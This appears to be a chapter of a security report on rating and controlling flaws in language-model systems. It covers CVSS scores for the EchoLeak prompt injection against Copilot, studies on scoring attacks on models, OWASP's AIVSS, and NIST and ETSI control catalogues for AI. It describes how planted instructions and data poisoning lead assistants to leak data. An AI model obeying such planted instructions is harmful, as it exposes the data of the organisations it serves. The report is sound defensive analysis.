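CVSS 3.1 calculates a score from eight judgements about a flaw. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, publishes the formula and the numerical value of each judgement. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) agreed on six of the eight judgements when scoring EchoLeak.

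| Judgement | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Harm to confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Harm to integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Harm to availability | None (0) | None (0) |

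The top four rows give the exploitability, which is the same for both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The bottom three rows give a combined harm, 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability):

- Microsoft: 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568
- NVD: 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56

Scope decides how the formula converts this into an impact:

- Microsoft (changed): 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717
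- NVD (unchanged): 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

The final step adds impact to exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changed, and rounds up to one decimal place:

- Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, so 9.3, which is critical
- NVD: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, so 7.5, which is high

Scope accounts for more of the gap than integrity. Changing only the scope rating would have raised NVD's score by 1.1, while changing only the integrity rating would have raised it by 0.7.

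Scope asks whether a flaw in one component can harm resources that a different "security authority" controls. The published vectors don't include reasons, but both answers are defensible. Copilot's flaw exposed mailboxes and files that exist independently of Copilot, which supports Microsoft's answer. But Copilot read only what the employee could already read within Microsoft 365, so NVD could treat everything as one system. The definition predates assistants that read data from across a whole company on a user's behalf.

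The difference over integrity is similar. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information. A score of "low" is plausible because the attacker could influence Copilot's answer, but so is "none", since the attack did not need to alter any stored file.

Microsoft and NVD both scored EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction, which is also open to question. Under FIRST's definition, an attack requires user interaction if another user, or a process that a user starts, must take part. EchoLeak required no click, but an employee still had to ask Copilot a question. The table shows how each choice affects the score.

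| Scope | Integrity | No user interaction | User interaction required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) | 6.5 |

GitLab rated user interaction as "required" and attack complexity as "high" for its own prompt injection flaw. FIRST reserves "high" for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control. If EchoLeak were given both of these ratings, it would score 6.9 with Microsoft's values for the other metrics and 5.3 with NVD's. Informed people could therefore rate the same flaw anywhere from medium to critical.

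The 1.8-point gap in EchoLeak's scores probably comes from the inputs to the CVSS equation, not the equation itself. The equation's designers asked experts to sort real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then hired mathematicians to fit a formula to the answers. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the formula with 12 experts and 66 combinations of judgements, which together cover 90% of NVD's vulnerabilities. Its scores differed from the nearest set consistent with the experts' opinions by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The study concerned vulnerabilities in general, so it does not settle whether the eight questions that supply the inputs suit a language model.

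FIRST also expects customers to adjust the base score to their own circumstances. A firm for which a leak would be catastrophic could raise NVD's 7.5 to 9.3, while one that a leak would barely harm could lower it to 5.7. Scores can also be adjusted over time as exploit code and fixes become available. Microsoft recorded that no exploit code was available and that an official fix existed, which lowers its own score from 9.3 to 8.1.

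### Scoring 56 attacks

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) examined whether traditional scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They chose 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, scored every attack with CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's Risk Rating and DREAD, an older system for rating threats. The researchers averaged the models' answers and reviewed their reasoning.

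For scoring systems that use numbers, the study measured the spread of each factor with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, which use categories, it used entropy. If all 56 attacks have the attack vector "network", the entropy is zero and that factor can't help rank the attacks by severity. An even split between two categories would give one bit, the maximum for two categories.

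The scores varied little across attacks. Factors with fixed sets of answers, like those in CVSS, were particularly poor at distinguishing between attacks, and systems with more general factors did somewhat better. This makes sense because an attacker can usually reach a chatbot over a network without special privileges, whatever the attack.

Using models as raters weakens the finding. Averaging three answers and rounding the result also tends to remove any variation between raters. To check their method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the models' ratings with official ones for nine old CVEs. The CVSS judgements matched completely for seven of the nine, but the SSVC judgements matched for only one. The nine were also conventional flaws with published scores, which the models may have seen in training, so they are an easier test than a new attack on a language model.

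### Attacks that combine several flaws

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept that CVSS distinguishes poorly between individual attacks on language models, and attribute this to scoring the attacks one at a time. A CVSS score describes a single flaw, so it cannot show that one flaw matters only after an attacker has exploited another, or that three modest flaws together expose a hospital's records. At the CVE Program's forum in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys likewise asked for records that show how vulnerabilities combine.

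Nagaraja and Bahsi instead use a tree with the attacker's goal at the top. To leak health records from an AI medical assistant, an attacker must first control what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's messages, before trying prompt injection. They give each step a CVSS exploitability score, combine the scores along each path, and assess the damage once, at the goal. A defence such as stronger login checks changes the scores of the steps it affects, so a hospital can compare what different defences achieve for their cost.

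In Nagaraja and Bahsi's case study, attack paths that used conventional hacking, attacks on the model and manipulated prompts often passed through the same few points, where one defence could block several paths. EchoLeak had this structure, since the leak required both that the model follow the attacker's instructions and that the rules on outgoing links have a gap. But many attacks on models have no CVE, and so no existing score to use, which meant that Nagaraja and Bahsi had to supply their own assumptions for those steps. The total score for a path can be no more reliable than these assumptions.

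### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI agents, called AIVSS. The current version dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP assumes that an agent's abilities make ordinary flaws more dangerous. For example, a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

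The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and rates the agent on ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat] × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation value runs from 1 down to 0.67 for the best-defended systems.

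Suppose the engineering firm's assistant has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, a researcher has demonstrated the flaw, and the ten factors add up to 4.5. Without mitigation, the score is 6 + 4 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 7.7, which raises the flaw from medium to high severity. The strongest mitigation would lower the score to 5.2.

The ten factors count equally, so an important safeguard may barely change the score. Requiring a person to approve every email might stop a contract from leaving the firm. Autonomy would drop from 1 to 0, but the score would fall only from 7.7 to 7.4 unless the assessor also changed the mitigation value. The formula also narrows the gaps between scores. On this assistant, flaws with CVSS scores of 4.0 and 8.0 would get 6.6 and 8.9, reducing a four-point gap to 2.3. If the existing systems already separate attacks too weakly, as Mansour Bahar and Wazan found, the formula makes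 the problem worse for flaws within one agent.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or to treat 9.7 as meaningfully worse than 9.4. It also forbids using CVSS 3.1 scores as a starting point, which rules out both of EchoLeak's published scores. OWASP has scored its own ten core risks for agents. These examples show how to apply the system, but not whether independent assessors would agree or whether high scores predict harm. A test of both would have separate teams score the same flaws, then compare their scores with each other and with later incidents.

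### How missing records distort the counts

Suppose two companies each fix 20 prompt injection flaws in a year, ten in software that customers install and ten on their own servers. One company adds all 20 to the public list, while the other follows a policy like OpenAI's and adds only the ten in installed software. If the second company then moves its whole product to the cloud, its count may drop to zero without any improvement in security.

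Gaps in CVE coverage carry over into incident collections, because many of them draw on vulnerability databases. OWASP's 7,714 records came partly from such databases, so they are less likely to include a flaw that a numbering authority declined to record. A missing login or an unsafe file format usually qualifies for a CVE, but a jailbreak often doesn't, and whether a prompt injection does depends on the vendor and where the software runs. Comparisons between attack classes are therefore biased towards showing that conventional flaws dominate. The attacks on Ray suggest that they may well dominate, but CVE counts would suggest this even if it were false.

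Missing identifiers can also hide real attacks. Security teams scan for known CVEs and use them to link break-ins at different companies. If attackers exploited the same unrecorded flaw at five firms, each might report an unexplained leak, and an analyst would have no common identifier to connect the incidents.

More records will not necessarily solve this. Speakers at the July forum reported that AI tools are producing far more vulnerability reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Most of these tools examine ordinary code, so they could make flaws specific to language models look even rarer by comparison. Several speakers also stressed that attackers exploit only a small and shrinking fraction of published vulnerabilities. Anyone counting attacks on AI would do better to record the incident, the cause and any CVE in separate fields, so that an attack still counts when the flaw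 behind it has no CVE.

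## Fitting security control catalogues to AI

CVE, CWE and CVSS describe flaws that somebody has already found. Many organisations use a catalogue of security controls to decide what protection a system needs before anyone finds a flaw in it. A control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place and can later check, such as giving employees only the access their jobs require. Digital Health Insights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) describes NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a widely used catalogue that NIST began adapting to AI in 2025. NIST's adaptations are not final yet, but the European standards body ETSI published a finished set of AI requirements in December 2025.

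### How organisations use SP 800-53

Each control in SP 800-53 has an identifier, such as RA-05 for vulnerability scanning, and a requirement stating what the organisation must do. Many requirements contain blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it scans. A discussion explains how to apply the control. Some controls have enhancements, numbered in brackets, that add more specific requirements.

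An organisation first judges how much harm a failure of the system would cause. It then adjusts the matching baseline, a ready-made set of controls for low, moderate or high impact. Assessors later check whether the controls work. For RA-05, they might ask the engineering firm for its scanning schedule and recent reports.

An overlay adapts these controls to a particular kind of system. Its writers can add, change or remove controls and set parameters, according to *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025). Overlays already exist for industrial equipment and high-performance computing. NIST does not require organisations to use the AI overlays.

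### Overlays still in draft

In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed five use cases for the AI overlays: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In the generative case, which closely resembles the engineering firm's assistant, employees use a language model, hosted by the organisation or a supplier, to summarise and analyse material from internal files or the web.

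The plan has since become five documents, with both kinds of agent in one volume.

| Planned document | Subject | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline with 11 worked controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Description of the use case |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Description of the use case |
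| IR 8605D | Using agents, alone or in groups | Descriptions of the use cases |

The outline dates from January 2026, when NIST (2026) planned to release full drafts of the first two documents between April and June and finish the series in 2027. In early December, the outline was still the newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The engineering firm's assistant is generative and acts as an agent when it sends email, so the volumes the firm most needs will probably be the last to appear.

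NIST's Cyber AI Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile, is less detailed. It builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes an organisation should achieve and leaves the choice of controls open. For each outcome, the draft adds considerations about AI and a proposed priority from 1 to 3. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) explains that security chiefs were busy with daily operations and wanted help with priorities. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing them in November, after three online working sessions in the spring. NIST plans another public draft and a third workshop before the final version.

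### ETSI's thirteen principles

The ETSI requirements grew out of a British government code of practice and earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI first published them in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The specification contains 13 principles and 72 more detailed items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. Its successor, EN 304 223, is a full European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

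ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles and arranges them by stage of the system's life cycle. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. All the examples in the table are requirements.

| Phase | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
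| Secure development | 5–9 | Publish cryptographic hashes of model components so that recipients can check them |
| Secure deployment | 10 | Tell users where and how the system will use and store their data |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | Log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13 | Securely delete data and configuration details when retiring a system |

To address data poisoning, ETSI recommends that developers who train on public data record each item's source, such as a web address, and the date they collected it. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record would help a developer check whether a reported attack had affected its training data, though it would not prevent the attack.

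ETSI assigns duties by role. If the engineering firm rents a model, it is a "system operator", and also a "data custodian" if it controls access to the documents the assistant reads. If it fine-tunes the model, it also becomes a "developer" and must provide security updates where possible, a duty a small firm could take on without realising it.

ETSI's provisions are mostly a sentence or two long, so an assessor has to decide what satisfies them. ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformance, TS 104 216. NIST's overlays could be easier to assess because assessors already have procedures for checking SP 800-53 controls.

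### Least privilege on the company assistant

Least privilege, AC-06 in the catalogue, needs little change because the firm can enforce it without knowing how the model works. NIST keeps the requirement as it is and adds guidance that it covers AI agents and other software as well as people. The guidance suggests separate identities for training processes and for the services that run models, with access only to specific datasets. An assessor would check the assistant's account like any other, by comparing the account's permissions with the work the assistant is meant to do.

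ETSI's requirement to grant permissions only "as required for functionality" depends on how the assistant's function is defined. An assistant that answers any question about any document seems to need access to everything, so the requirement does little to limit it. The firm has to narrow the function first, perhaps by having one assistant for contracts and another for personnel matters. Even then, an attacker may misuse a permission the assistant needs, as in EchoLeak.

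### Input validation without a fixed form

Input validation (SI-10) means checking that data has an acceptable form before a program uses it. Much of this still works for AI. In one of NIST's use cases for predictive AI, a model reads sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, and the platform can reject physically impossible temperatures. The engineering firm can limit the size and type of files that its assistant opens.

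A firm can't write a rule that recognises every harmful instruction. "Please send the signed contract to our new office" could be an ordinary request from a supplier or an attempt to steal the contract. ETSI requires developers and operators to apply "checks and sanitisation" to inputs, but it does not specify a check that would distinguish these two cases.

For a related control on malicious code, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as systems detect SQL injection. This can work for commands with a known syntax, but it would be a poor model for the later overlay on generative AI, given the NCSC's warning about the comparison with SQL injection.

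NIST also lists an enhancement that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This would block emails from strangers but not an email sent from a supplier's hijacked account. Checking the assistant's output is more reliable when that output has a fixed form, as a recipient's address does.

### What it means to patch a model

The flaw remediation control (SI-02) changes most when applied to language models. For ordinary software, it requires an organisation to correct flaws, test updates for effectiveness and side effects, and install security updates within a set time. These duties still make sense for a language model, but "correcting" a flaw can mean several things.

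| Fix | Who can make it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a tool, such as the addresses that the mail tool accepts | The firm | The model can still be misled |
| Change the system prompt or add a filter | The firm | Attackers may find wording that gets past it |
| Train the model further | The developer, or a firm with its own copy | Other behaviour may change |
| Return to an earlier version | Whoever controls which version runs | Older flaws may return |

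Only the third option changes the model's weights, and it is the least predictable because a developer can't retrain one behaviour without affecting others. For example, when OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to resist planted instructions, the model also became slightly worse at ordinary chat.

ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating the security tests, but it does not define "major". NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, so a firm that retests only after large updates could miss a significant change. A rented model may also change when the supplier updates it, so ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and versioned interfaces, which let customers test a new model before they switch.

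Checking a fix takes at least three kinds of test: the original attack, reworded versions of it, and ordinary tasks. Each needs many attempts because the model's output varies. If an attack worked in 3% of attempts before retraining and retraining changed nothing, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 consecutive failures. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and they apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

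Side effects are just as hard to measure. If the assistant completes 180 of 200 routine tasks before retraining and 170 afterwards, the drop may be damage from retraining or normal variation. Running the old model twice on the same tasks would show how much variation to expect.

Developers can still fix many flaws in AI products. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation found vulnerabilities at three leading American AI companies, including a chain of flaws that could compromise ChatGPT's agent mode, and that the companies fixed all of them. NIST does not specify whether the fixes changed the models or the software around them, so it is unclear how far this experience applies to patching models.

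The January outline omits SI-02, the control for flaw remediation. NIST calls its list incomplete and assumes organisations already have the moderate baseline, which includes SI-02. But the outline gives AI guidance for other controls in that baseline, and flaw remediation needs such guidance more than most. NIST could usefully add a parameter for the highest attack success rate an organisation will accept after a fix.

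### Whether AI needs new controls

The outline gives some support to the view that existing catalogues mostly suffice. It names 59 controls and enhancements, all of them already in SP 800-53. NIST worked through 11 in detail and listed another 48 for possible inclusion.

| Change in the 11 worked examples | Number |
|---|---|
| AI guidance added to the discussion | 11 |
| Parameter set | 1 |
| Requirement reworded | 0 |
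| New control written | 0 |

The one parameter concerns vulnerability scanning, which NIST would have organisations repeat after significant changes to a model.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because NIST built the list by matching attacks in its taxonomy to existing SP 800-53 controls, a method that can't produce a new control. NIST presents the list as illustrative and asks readers to suggest additions. The outline also covers only predictive AI, where prompt injection matters less and the model usually has no tools to misuse, so the overlay on agents will be a much harder test.

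Reusing a control can still involve extra work. Six of the 11 worked examples are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that fully met that baseline might still have to introduce those six. A small firm that had never used SP 800-53 would have far more to do.

There are also practical reasons to keep the existing catalogue. NIST expects controls for AI to be "largely" similar to those for other software, and many organisations already have staff and procedures for those controls. When NIST asked for comments on agent security in January 2026, the most common position was to extend its existing frameworks, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who supported this. The position may be right, but it also suits large suppliers that already follow SP 800-53, because they would avoid the cost of a second system.

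Supporters of new controls can point out that an existing control may seem to cover AI systems without protecting them. The SP 800-53 enhancement "Predictable Behavior", for example, says a system should respond to invalid input in a predictable, documented way. A language model that samples its words partly at random can't easily meet that requirement, and the platform may not recognise a malicious email as invalid. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel threats and that established security practices remain relevant but need adaptation. NIST has asked whether SP 800-53 has gaps and whether to fill them in the overlays, in the catalogue or in separate guidance.

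The firm can use existing controls to require most of what it needs for the company assistant, including narrow permissions, records of the context window and tests after each model update. The main gap is technical knowledge. NIST could easily write a control that required a model never to follow instructions in outside text, but nobody yet knows how to meet it reliably. The case for new requirements is strongest for agents. One example is a rule that an agent must lose access to certain tools once it has read untrusted text. NIST could write this as guidance under least privilege, but a separate control would be easier for assessors to check and harder for firms to overlook.

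Neither NIST's overlay documents nor ETSI's standard reports whether organisations that adopt these measures suffer fewer incidents. NIST has not finalised any of its overlays, and ETSI's standard is only a year old. Counting incidents could also mislead, because firms that adopt the controls would keep better logs and so might discover more attacks. A fairer study would give similar firms the same monitoring, introduce the controls at some of them first, and compare how often attacks caused harm.
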